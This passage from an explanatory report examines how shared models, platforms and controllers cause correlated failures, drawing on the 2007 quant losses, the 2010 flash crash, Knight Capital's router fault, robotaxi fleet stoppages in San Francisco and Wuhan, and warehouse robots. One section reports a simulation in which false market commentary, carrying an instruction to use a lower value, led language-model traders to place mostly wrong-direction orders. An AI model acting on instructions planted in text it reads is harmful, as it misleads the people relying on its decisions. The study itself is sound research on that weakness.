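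Borrowing made this worse. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, owns $400 million of shares and has shorted another $400 million, and must keep its combined positions within eight times its own money. If the shares it owns fall by 2% and the ones it has shorted rise by 2%, it loses $16 million. Its positions still total $800 million, but the limit is now 8 × $84 million = $672 million, so it has to close $128 million of them. It sells shares that are already falling and buys back shares that are already rising, which hurts every fund with a similar portfolio. Funds that cut their positions also missed part of the recovery on the 10th.

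Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. With N shares, the weight on share i is −(1/N)(Rᵢ − Rₘ), where Rᵢ is the share's return the previous day and Rₘ is the average return. If three shares returned 3%, 0% and −3%, the weights are −1%, 0 and 1%. The strategy makes money when prices reverse and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction, as happens when someone sells the same shares for days. It lost heavily in August 2007 but showed no stress during an earlier crisis in August 1998, which suggests that the funds had become more closely connected.

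Khandani and Lo's follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), traced the trouble to July, when funds were already reducing their positions. Its simulations suggest that there were two bursts of selling, on the mornings of 1 and 6 August, and that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew from the market starting on 8 August. Khandani and Lo called their original account tentative, and the later one still relies on simulation.

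These funds used similar methods, so they held similar shares, and losses spread from one fund to the next through market prices. This happened even though no controller or shared platform linked their decisions. Each fund could look safe by itself because it typically spread its money over several hundred positions. A city with 20 separate controllers could have the same problem if they all planned to draw on the same power reserve in a shortage.

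### 6 May 2010: programs reacting to one another

The crash of 2010 took minutes. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from a joint report on what followed, written by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

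High volume often means that buyers are plentiful, but volume also rises when many traders rush to sell. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), traders exchanged about 74,000 E-minis in the five minutes from 2:30 and about 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. The program's rule of selling 9% of volume therefore called for selling roughly 6,600 contracts in the first period and 22,000 in the second, more than three times as many, while the price was falling.

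By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, played down the large seller's role in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010), which put the seller's share at less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. The seller's program was therefore selling below its target rate when the price fell fastest. It also sold more than half of its contracts after the market had turned upwards. CME had an interest in defending its customers and its exchange, but these figures are evidence against the view that one big order explains the crash.

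Using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not start it. These programs often take the last few contracts available at a given price just before the price moves. In a falling market, they sell to the last buyers at that price before slower sellers can. Market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, lose money as a result, which gives them a reason to hold fewer contracts. They can then absorb less when a large seller arrives. The researchers could not measure these losses directly because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data.

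The programs belonged to competing firms and had different purposes, so the crash is evidence about how separate systems interact. It shows that differences in design do not always keep such systems safe.

### How a five-second pause worked

At 2:45:28, the exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds to prevent a cascade of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange's system paused trading if pending stop orders would have moved the E-mini beyond a range of six index points, about 0.6% of its price at the time. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

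The pause was an independent check on the trading programs. It ran on the exchange's own system and used the exchange's list of orders, and no trader's program could overrule it. It also worked without anyone having to find out which program was at fault.

CME Group and Kirilenko et al. both credit the pause with helping the market recover. The pause came when further stop orders would have pushed the price lower, so it is not surprising that it coincided with the lowest price. The recovery afterwards is better evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can know whether buyers would have returned anyway.

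The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture under its own rules, but orders moved to other exchanges that had not slowed trading. Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds later. Accenture traded at one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The orders moved to other exchanges much as load moves to other power lines when a relay disconnects an overloaded one.

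The exchanges also had broader halts that took effect if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%, but it fell by only about 9%. Afterwards, CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses and price limits in all these markets. Uniform rules make sense because, when rules differ, orders move to whichever exchange is still open.

Regulators and exchanges soon tried pausing trading in individual shares. Under the trial described in PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes would stop trading for five minutes. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later rule that pauses trading for two minutes if S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5% within an hour outside US trading hours. Kirilenko and colleagues favour more of these short pauses, with a coordinated reopening so that traders don't race one another again.

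Delaying a trade by five seconds usually does little harm. A city could pause its car chargers in the same way, but stopping its flood pumps during a storm would be dangerous, so they would need a fallback that keeps them running.

### August 2012: one faulty router

The US broker Knight Capital used an automatic router called SMARS to split each incoming stock order into smaller ones and send them to different trading venues. This makes Knight the closest of the three cases to unified control, although the router did only one job.

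The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a router function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight's engineers moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. In July 2012, they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and set it to be activated by the same order marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth.

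When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer count completed trades, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted long positions of $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion, and it lost more than $460 million.

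Knight's attempted repair spread the problem. Staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and the marked orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Airlines repaired their A320s by going back to earlier software, but at Knight the meaning of the marker had changed, so the earlier software was the dangerous version. A city that kept its old controllers as a fallback would need to keep testing them with current data.

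Several checks could have prevented the failure or limited the loss:

| Check | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Compare orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Nothing adequate |
| Block new orders once the whole firm has too much money at risk | No automatic block |
| Limit the account that collected the unexplained trades | A $2 million limit that could not stop orders |
| Watch the firm's positions | A screen with no alerts and no limits shown, which lagged in heavy trading |
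| Reject orders at extreme prices | A cap that did not cover these 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened |
| Warn staff of errors | 97 automatic emails before the opening, which staff generally did not read |
| Have a second technician check new installations | No such requirement for the router |
| Tell staff when to disconnect a faulty system | No procedure |

The first check did not require any information about Power Peg. A simple program could have added up the shares customers had ordered and blocked anything beyond that total. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The firm's unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit.

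Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

An exchange's price pauses are a weaker check on this kind of fault. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But a rule triggered by a 10% move within five minutes can miss a move that takes 45 minutes. An exchange also cannot tell which orders a broker's customers placed, so the broker has to check that itself.

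Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

### Language models in a simulated market

Andrew Lo, who investigated the losses of August 2007, also helped run a simulation of AI traders published in September 2026. In it, Ross and colleagues first tested whether different models trade alike. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and measured how closely the remaining parts matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

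More capable models had more similar leftover behaviour. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity among pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Capability accounted for most of this, and coming from the same company made no significant difference.

The finding about companies is weak evidence because no company made more than two of the seven models, so at most three of the 21 pairs could have come from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and did find that models from the same company shared more wrong answers. The evidence for the finding about capability is also weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each model appears in six pairs.

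The researchers then simulated a market in a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. In each round, the price changed according to

new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) / N,

where N is the number of traders and δ sets how strongly their orders move the price. Some traders were copies of one language model, which saw a noisy estimate of the true value. The others traded at random.

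Prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. When every trader used a language model, the average pricing error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively. It traded about 1.5 units for each point of error in the price, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet. Sonnet scored highest of the three on general tests, so general ability did not predict which model would price the asset best.

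In another test, all the traders read the same eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was mixed and neutral, language models still priced the asset better than random traders did. In the other condition, all eight pieces falsely stated that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. The pricing error in markets with only language models was then five to seven times the error in markets with only random traders.

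If the true value of an asset is 120 and the price is 100, a trader should buy. A trader who believes that 120 is 25% too high will value the asset at 120 / 1.25 = 96 and sell. Under neutral commentary, all of the models' orders pushed the price in the right direction. Under false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Adding more copies of a model didn't help, because they all read the same commentary.

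The test partly measures obedience, since the commentary contained an instruction as well as a false claim. The comparison with random traders also does not show whether people or conventional programs would have done better. Each market contained only one family of models, and the researchers ran each condition of this test only three times. Real markets have many assets, and traders who suspect a story is false can look for other evidence.

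The simulation also cannot show whether mixing models from several companies would have reduced the damage. In Ross and colleagues' mathematical model, mixing removes errors that come from a model family's shared training but not those that come from shared circumstances. In their market, the main shared circumstance was that all agents began with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or reached their holding limits at similar times. The funds of August 2007 may have had a similar problem with their borrowing limits.

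These traders shared a model, but the test with false commentary is still relevant to unified control, because one controller that relied on a false report could place all the wrong orders in the market by itself.

### Why less herding is compatible with shared mistakes

One study seems to be evidence against this. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models copied other traders less than people did. They repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and averaged the models' results. In the original experiment, 32 financial professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each received a private hint about the value and could see what others had done.

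The models acted on their private hints in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51% for people. They disregarded their hints because of other people's trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring one's own information to follow others, and they explicitly exclude cases where many traders use similar models. The traders in their experiment had separate hints, but in the false-commentary test by Ross and colleagues, all the traders read the same text, so they could make the same mistake without copying anyone.

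Suppose 11 traders each get a separate hint that is right 70% of the time, and each acts on it. If the hints are independent, a majority of the traders will be wrong in about 8% of cases, and all 11 will be wrong in about one case in 560,000. If they all get the same hint, all 11 will be wrong in 30% of cases. Relying on one's own information is therefore good for a group only if its members have different information.

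The models also relied too much on their hints. Other people's trades can reveal useful information, and following them is sometimes the most profitable choice. The models followed them more often when Hansen and Lee explained how to make the best decisions, but still too rarely. A bank that tuned its models for profit might therefore get more herding than the main experiment suggests.

In another variation, the hints came as colours. The models did well when green meant that the asset was probably valuable and red meant that it probably wasn't, but they made very few rational decisions when the researchers swapped the colours. Hansen and Lee think the models had picked up human associations with the two colours. Several models might share this weakness, so a market full of such traders could go wrong all at once even if each had separate information.

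### Dependence on a few model providers

Regulators have warned about financial firms behaving alike and depending on the same suppliers. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision set out two scenarios for AI's effects in a February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025). *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (Treasury & Risk, 2025) quoted Barr's warning that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk". Hansen and Lee note that in 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised a related concern that if many firms use AI, their methods may become more alike and markets more correlated.

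A second provider would protect banks against an outage at the first, but not against a blind spot that both providers' models share. The banks could then all make the same bad trades even though every service was running normally.

A bank that rents a model may also be unable to find such a blind spot. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. Commercial secrecy can stop developers from sharing what they know, and some risks arise only when a bank combines products from several suppliers. Knight's engineers could not quickly find the fault in a router they had written themselves, and a bank with a rented model would have less to examine.

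UK financial regulation holds people inside each firm responsible, assuming they can foresee and control the firm's risks. In a 2026 review of AI in retail finance, the Financial Conduct Authority warned that regulators might be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI's decision. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, argue that regulation should also cover the companies that develop and adapt the models.

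The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has urged regulators to run a stress test for AI in finance. Testing each bank separately could miss the danger that appeared in August 2007, when each fund seemed well diversified. A better test would give several firms' models the same false news at the same moment, add up their sell orders and estimate whether the remaining buyers could absorb them. Regulators could also cut off one provider's model for all its customers at once and see which firms could still trade safely.

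## Robot fleets: robotaxis and warehouse robots

Several companies run large fleets of driverless taxis in public traffic. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, many of these cars stopped at about the same time and blocked roads. Each car steers and brakes by itself, so neither fleet was fully under unified control, but both relied on help from a centre.

### How a robotaxi fleet divides control

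At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres every second, which is too fast to rely on a distant computer for braking, so each robotaxi has its own sensors and computer. The driving software is usually the same throughout the fleet, which makes it a shared model. A cloud service matches cars with passengers, sends out maps and software updates, and can order cars to park or leave an area. The software can request help from remote staff when its confidence is low.

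Remote staff have more control over some robotaxis than others. A Waymo car may prompt a person to confirm its interpretation of a junction, but the car still does the driving. A law in Chongqing provides for a safety officer to take over a car through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models.

The cars in a robotaxi fleet usually run the same model on a shared platform, with only some decisions made centrally. When something unusual happens across a city, the shared model can cause hundreds of cars to send the same question to one group of people, who have to answer all of them.

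### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A power cut on 20 December 2025 hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals on major roads. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests human confirmation that this is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in a "concentrated spike". Staff fell behind, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

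The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. In its account, the company does not say how many requests there were, how many cars stopped or how long the delays lasted, but a simple model shows how quickly such a backlog can form.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 10 requests for help a minute, and 20 remote staff can each answer two a minute, or 40 in all. If the cars send requests independently, the chance of more than 40 in any minute is less than one in a trillion. If the power fails, each moving car meets an unlit traffic light every two minutes and requests help at one in ten of them, so the fleet starts to send 50 requests a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue grows until only 800 cars are moving and sending 40 requests a minute. The other 200 are waiting at junctions,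 for about five minutes each.

If the jams then double the time each answer takes, 600 cars will each stand still for half an hour. If the cars send requests at one dark signal in 20 instead of one in ten, the staff can keep up from the start, and only about a dozen cars are waiting at any moment. Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If that halved the requests, it could remove nearly the whole queue.

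The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered several explanations before Waymo published its own. The power cut might also have disabled wireless links, the cars might have rejected everything the staff suggested, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo's account supports the idea of an overload but does not cover how well the company managed the queue.

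Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that a system that handles each car independently may be bad at clearing such jams. Suppose ten cars stand in a line and each can move only after the one ahead. If staff start with the front car and work backwards, they give ten answers. If they start at the back, and every car that can't move rejoins the queue for help in the same order, they give 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. Choosing the right order requires seeing the whole line, so this criticism is an argument for more central coordination.

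Waymo took central control later in the outage, when city officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. It paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The cars' own sensors could not have detected the city's request, so getting them out of the way depended on the same centre that had delayed them by becoming a bottleneck.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

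At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic officer said a malfunction had affected at least 100 of them, Reuters (2026) reported. Police said that nobody was hurt, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped taxis.

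One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his taxi stopped. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that customer service did not answer his calls and that the car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. If the car moved under its own power, its driving system was probably still working at that point.

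Other passengers had different experiences of remote help. One reached an agent through the emergency button in little more than ten seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said that the system cut off every emergency call and that it took more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Baidu's staff may have been overloaded, as Waymo's were, but a few passengers' accounts can't establish that.

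The cause is also uncertain:

| Explanation | Who gave it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A system failure | Wuhan police | Preliminary finding |
| A network problem | An automated message in one car and an agent on the phone | Statements on the night, without details |
| A broken link between the cars and the central system | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University | Inference from many cars stopping together |
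| An unexpected event that triggered a safety self-check | An unnamed industry insider | Conjecture |

In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and stopped because their safety rules required it, but gave no source. A Wuhan transport official had said on 2 April that the investigation's findings would be public. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, and no official findings are known to have appeared by late November.

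Because the cause is not known, it is hard to say whether the shared platform, the shared model or the unified control failed. A lost data link would be a platform failure, a bug that stopped many cars under the same conditions would be a model failure, and a mistaken order to stop would be a control failure. Any of these could have left 100 cars standing in traffic, but a second mobile network would help only with a lost data link. Knowing how many other Apollo Go cars in Wuhan kept driving, and whether they used the same software or network, would also be useful.

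On an earnings call in May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, referred to "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not mention the outage in Wuhan, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

### The suspension and return of permits

In April, three Chinese government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety. The government also stopped issuing new permits, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). This prevented companies across the industry from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities, although the technical failure had been confined to Baidu's fleet. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were working normally.

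The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Tessier (2026) notes in *Robotaxis en Chine* that this permit covers only tests and does not allow a commercial service without a safety driver. Other cities still had to do their own safety assessments before allowing new trials.

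Apollo Go had also suspended service in several other cities. By late June, it was operating normally again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing or Hefei, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026).

Apollo Go's return to Wuhan has been slower and less clear. In early August, Phoenix reported that people could book rides in three districts. A month later, FintecDaily found that passengers in one of them could complete trips, while users in another waited a long time without getting a car. Full service had still not resumed in late November, almost eight months after the stoppage. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) that, according to city officials, Apollo Go was running road tests in one development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial trial.

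### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually a good fallback when one robotaxi can't handle a situation. The car blocks a lane for a while, other drivers go around it, and a crew comes to move it. But help and spare road space in a city are limited. If a company has ten recovery crews and each takes half an hour to clear a car, a single stopped car is gone in half an hour, but clearing 100 takes five hours.

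Many stopped cars can also block the detours that make one stopped car harmless. If an ambulance can take any of three parallel bridges, one stopped car can block at most one of them. If 100 stopped cars give each bridge an independent one-in-three chance of being blocked, the chance that all three are blocked is 1 in 27.

A rule that makes a car stop is safest when the other cars keep working, and much less safe if one event triggers it in all of them. The same was true of the shutdown rule in Ariane 5's measuring units.

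The formal definitions for driverless cars do not fully address this. A car at Level 4, the usual level for robotaxis, should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of this condition needs a minimum standard. He suggests that a car arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system can depend on a person to take over, if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help in a way a human driver would not.

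Stopping can still be the right choice for a whole fleet. If every car has a bug that makes it fail to detect pedestrians, 100 stopped cars blocking lanes are safer than 100 moving ones. The fallback should therefore depend on what has failed.

### Fallbacks that rely less on the centre

A car that has lost its data link may still have working cameras, maps and brakes, so it has better options than stopping where it is. These are some possible fallbacks:

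| What has failed | What the car could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff answer too slowly | Take a route that avoids the difficult junction, or wait in a side street | The detour may have the same problem |
| The link to the cloud | Finish the trip or drive to a nearby parking place | The car may not receive news of a road closure |
| The main driving computer | Use a simpler backup computer to pull over | The backup may share the fault |
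| The driving software in every car | Stop as soon as it is safe | Many cars still stop together |

If 100 cars lose their link to the cloud service and all head for the nearest car park, they may block its entrance. The cloud service can see the whole fleet, so it could prevent this by regularly assigning each car a different emergency parking place while the link still works. Each car could then drive to its own place without further instructions.

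China's new national standard addresses part of the problem. The draft completed in June allows remote assistance, but the automated system should not rely on it to drive, according to 王. If communications become unstable or remote help fails, the car has to handle the situation itself, for example by stopping safely. TechNode reports that the final standard also covers remote assistance. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires manufacturers to run simulations, field tests and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

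A local fallback can still make many cars stop at once. If 100 cars lose the same network and all carry out the same safe stop, each may have done what the rule requires, but together they could block traffic unless they leave the lanes first. Testing one car with its link cut would not show whether the roadside has room for all of them.

Another remedy is to have more people at the centre. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, normally require one remote safety officer for each car. With approval, one officer can supervise up to three. The company must also send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. These ratios would make a backlog like San Francisco's much less likely, because at least 34 officers would be available if 100 cars all needed help. But they would remove much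 of the saving from having no drivers, and remote officers can't connect to any of the cars if the network is down.

Better training could help remote assistants answer faster. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (August 2026) offers companies guidance on training and assessing them. In the earlier example, though, the fleet needed 50 answers a minute and had the staff for 40, so even skilled assistants would have needed a way to decide which cars to help first.

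Smith and Matt Wansley, another legal scholar, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and recovery crews, and cities that depend heavily on driverless cars. They want local officials involved because these officials often understand the risks well but have little power over the companies. A company and a city could rehearse together by cutting the link to a few cars, then to all the cars in one district at night, and counting how many leave the traffic lanes without help.

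### One repair for thousands of cars

Sharing software also lets a company correct a mistake everywhere. Waymo prepared updates for its whole fleet within days of the San Francisco outage. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 of Waymo's cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A recall of driving software usually means sending the cars a new version, which can be much faster than bringing thousands of vehicles to a garage or retraining thousands of human drivers.

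Only some of the cars in the same recall had driven into construction sites, but all of them needed a remedy because they shared a weakness, as in the A320 recall.

A company can quickly send a software fix to every car in its fleet, but if the fix doesn't work, every car still has the fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after the company had updated its software to prevent this.

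Companies can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a few cars first. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, and an update introduces a fault that occurs on average once every 100,000 miles. If 1% of the cars get the update, they drive 6,000 miles a day in total, and the fault takes about 17 days to appear on average. If the whole fleet had received the update, the fault would have occurred about 100 times by then. The drawback is that any fault the update was meant to fix remains in the other 3,960 cars for those 17 days.

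A trial on a few cars can also miss a fault that only a rare event triggers. If the power stays on during those 17 days, the trial will not show how the new version handles 7,000 dark signals. Simulations can help, but they have to include the queue for remote staff and the cars blocking one another, as well as how a single car behaves at a junction.

### What crash records measure

Robotaxis appear to have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025) at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. In November 2026, Baidu's Robin Li said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*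 (2026). Both comparisons come from companies that sell robotaxi rides, though Waymo's study describes its methods in far more detail than a speech can.

These figures are good evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about the chance of a joint failure. Suppose human drivers would have 25 serious crashes a year over the distance a fleet covers, and the fleet normally has four. Suppose also that once every ten years, on average, a shared fault causes 50 serious crashes in a day. Over many years, the fleet would average nine serious crashes a year, still 64% fewer than human drivers. But there is about a 90% chance that the shared fault would not appear in the first year, and the record would then show 84% fewer.

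Adding more cars does little to show whether a citywide event would make the whole fleet fail. One ordinary day of driving by 4,000 cars with the same software provides a lot of evidence about everyday crashes, but only about one day's evidence about fleet-wide failure. Even 100 million miles driven without a power cut reveal little about how the fleet would behave during one.

A robotaxi fleet's record in its first few cities may not apply to the next one. Waymo had spread to 15 US cities by August 2026, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). However, a lesson from any city can improve the software in all of them.

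Crash records also leave out much of the harm from a stoppage. A robotaxi that keeps an ambulance from reaching a patient may not appear in the crash figures. Apollo Go delivered 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, which ended on the day of the Wuhan stoppage. Even if all roughly 100 stopped cars had been carrying passengers, the stoppage would have interrupted only about one ride in 32,000. That average doesn't reflect that the interruptions happened on the same evening in the same city.

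Human drivers can also fail together, as when they crash in the same fog or crowd onto the same roads in an evacuation. In San Francisco, Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals, which affected everyone. A fair comparison would measure how much longer the jams lasted because of the robotaxis, and whether the robotaxis delayed emergency crews more than the same number of human drivers would have.

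### DeepFleet and warehouse robots

Amazon's warehouse robots operate in a simpler environment than robotaxis and can be coordinated more closely. They carry goods across floors that are mostly closed to people, and all the robots on a floor belong to the same company. When Amazon introduced DeepFleet in July 2025, shortly after deploying its millionth robot, it said the AI model would reduce the robots' travel time by 10%.

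*DeepFleet* (Agaskar et al., 2025) describes four versions of the model, all trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots to predict how robots will move. The two versions that did best both use the fact that a robot mainly affects others nearby. One works from the area around each robot, and the other represents the whole floor as a network of connected places. The paper measures how well the model predicts movement, but not how a working warehouse performs when the model routes its robots, so it does not test Amazon's 10% figure.

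Better predictions can help prevent jams. If a model predicts that 30 robots will reach the same aisle in the next minute, planning software can reroute some of them before a queue forms. This is unified control if one system issues all the routes. If 50 warehouses each run their own copy of the model, they share a model rather than a single controller, so a bad route in one warehouse does not directly block robots in another.

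Stopping is also a much better fallback in a warehouse than on a road. If all the robots on a closed floor stop, parcels arrive late, whereas stopped robotaxis can block an ambulance. Warehouse staff can restart the robots one area at a time. People who enter the floor to clear a fault still need protection from robots that start moving again, and an emergency stop with its own circuit would give them a safeguard that doesn't depend on the controller.

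The claimed gain could outweigh fairly frequent stoppages. If a robot spent all its working time travelling, a 10% cut in travel time would let it make 11% more trips. A warehouse that lost one whole day in 30 would then still do about as much work in the other 29 days as it used to do in 32. The real gain would be smaller, because robots also wait, charge and load. Even so, Amazon could reasonably accept a risk of stoppages that a city could not accept for its flood pumps.

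Amazon does not appear to have published failure rates for DeepFleet, so it is unclear how often the system's errors stop work on a warehouse floor or whether they have affected several warehouses at once. Simultaneous failures would be more disruptive than the same number of separate ones. When one warehouse stops, Amazon can send some of its orders to others, but a bad update that stopped many warehouses on the same day would remove that option.

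## Attacks on central controllers and shared software

Attacks differ from accidents because an attacker can wait for the coldest night, look for the weakest way in and damage many systems within hours. Merging a city's 20 controllers into one reduces the attack surface but increases the loss from any one breach.

### Fewer ways in, with more behind each

Suppose attackers have a 5% chance per year of breaching each of the 20 old controllers, independently of the others. The council's new controller is better defended, so attackers have only a 1% chance per year of breaching it, but a breach gives them all 20 systems.

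| | 20 separate controllers | One controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average systems lost a year | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 64% | 1% |
| Chance of losing five or more | 0.26% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 20 | about 1 in 10^26 | 1% |

The merger cuts the average number of systems lost from 20 × 0.05 = 1 to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, making the city five times safer by that measure. But it raises the chance of losing all 20 from 0.05^20, which is practically zero, to 1 in 100. Losing four or more systems is still slightly less likely after the merger (1% against 1.6%), but losing five or more is about four times as likely. As with accidental failures, the choice depends on how many systems the city can lose at once and still cope.

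The figure of 1 in 10^26 holds only if breaches of the separate controllers are independent. If one maintenance contractor uses the same password for all 20 old controllers, and attackers have a 1% chance of stealing it, there is also at least a 1% chance that all 20 are breached at once. The city would then face the frequent small breaches as well as the rare total one, so merging would be safer.

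The calculation may also understate the risk of the new controller, because attackers have reason to spend more time and money on a single target that gives access to 20 systems. If the extra effort pushed the chance of a breach above 5%, the merger would increase the average loss too.

### Poland, December 2025: many small sites with weak defences

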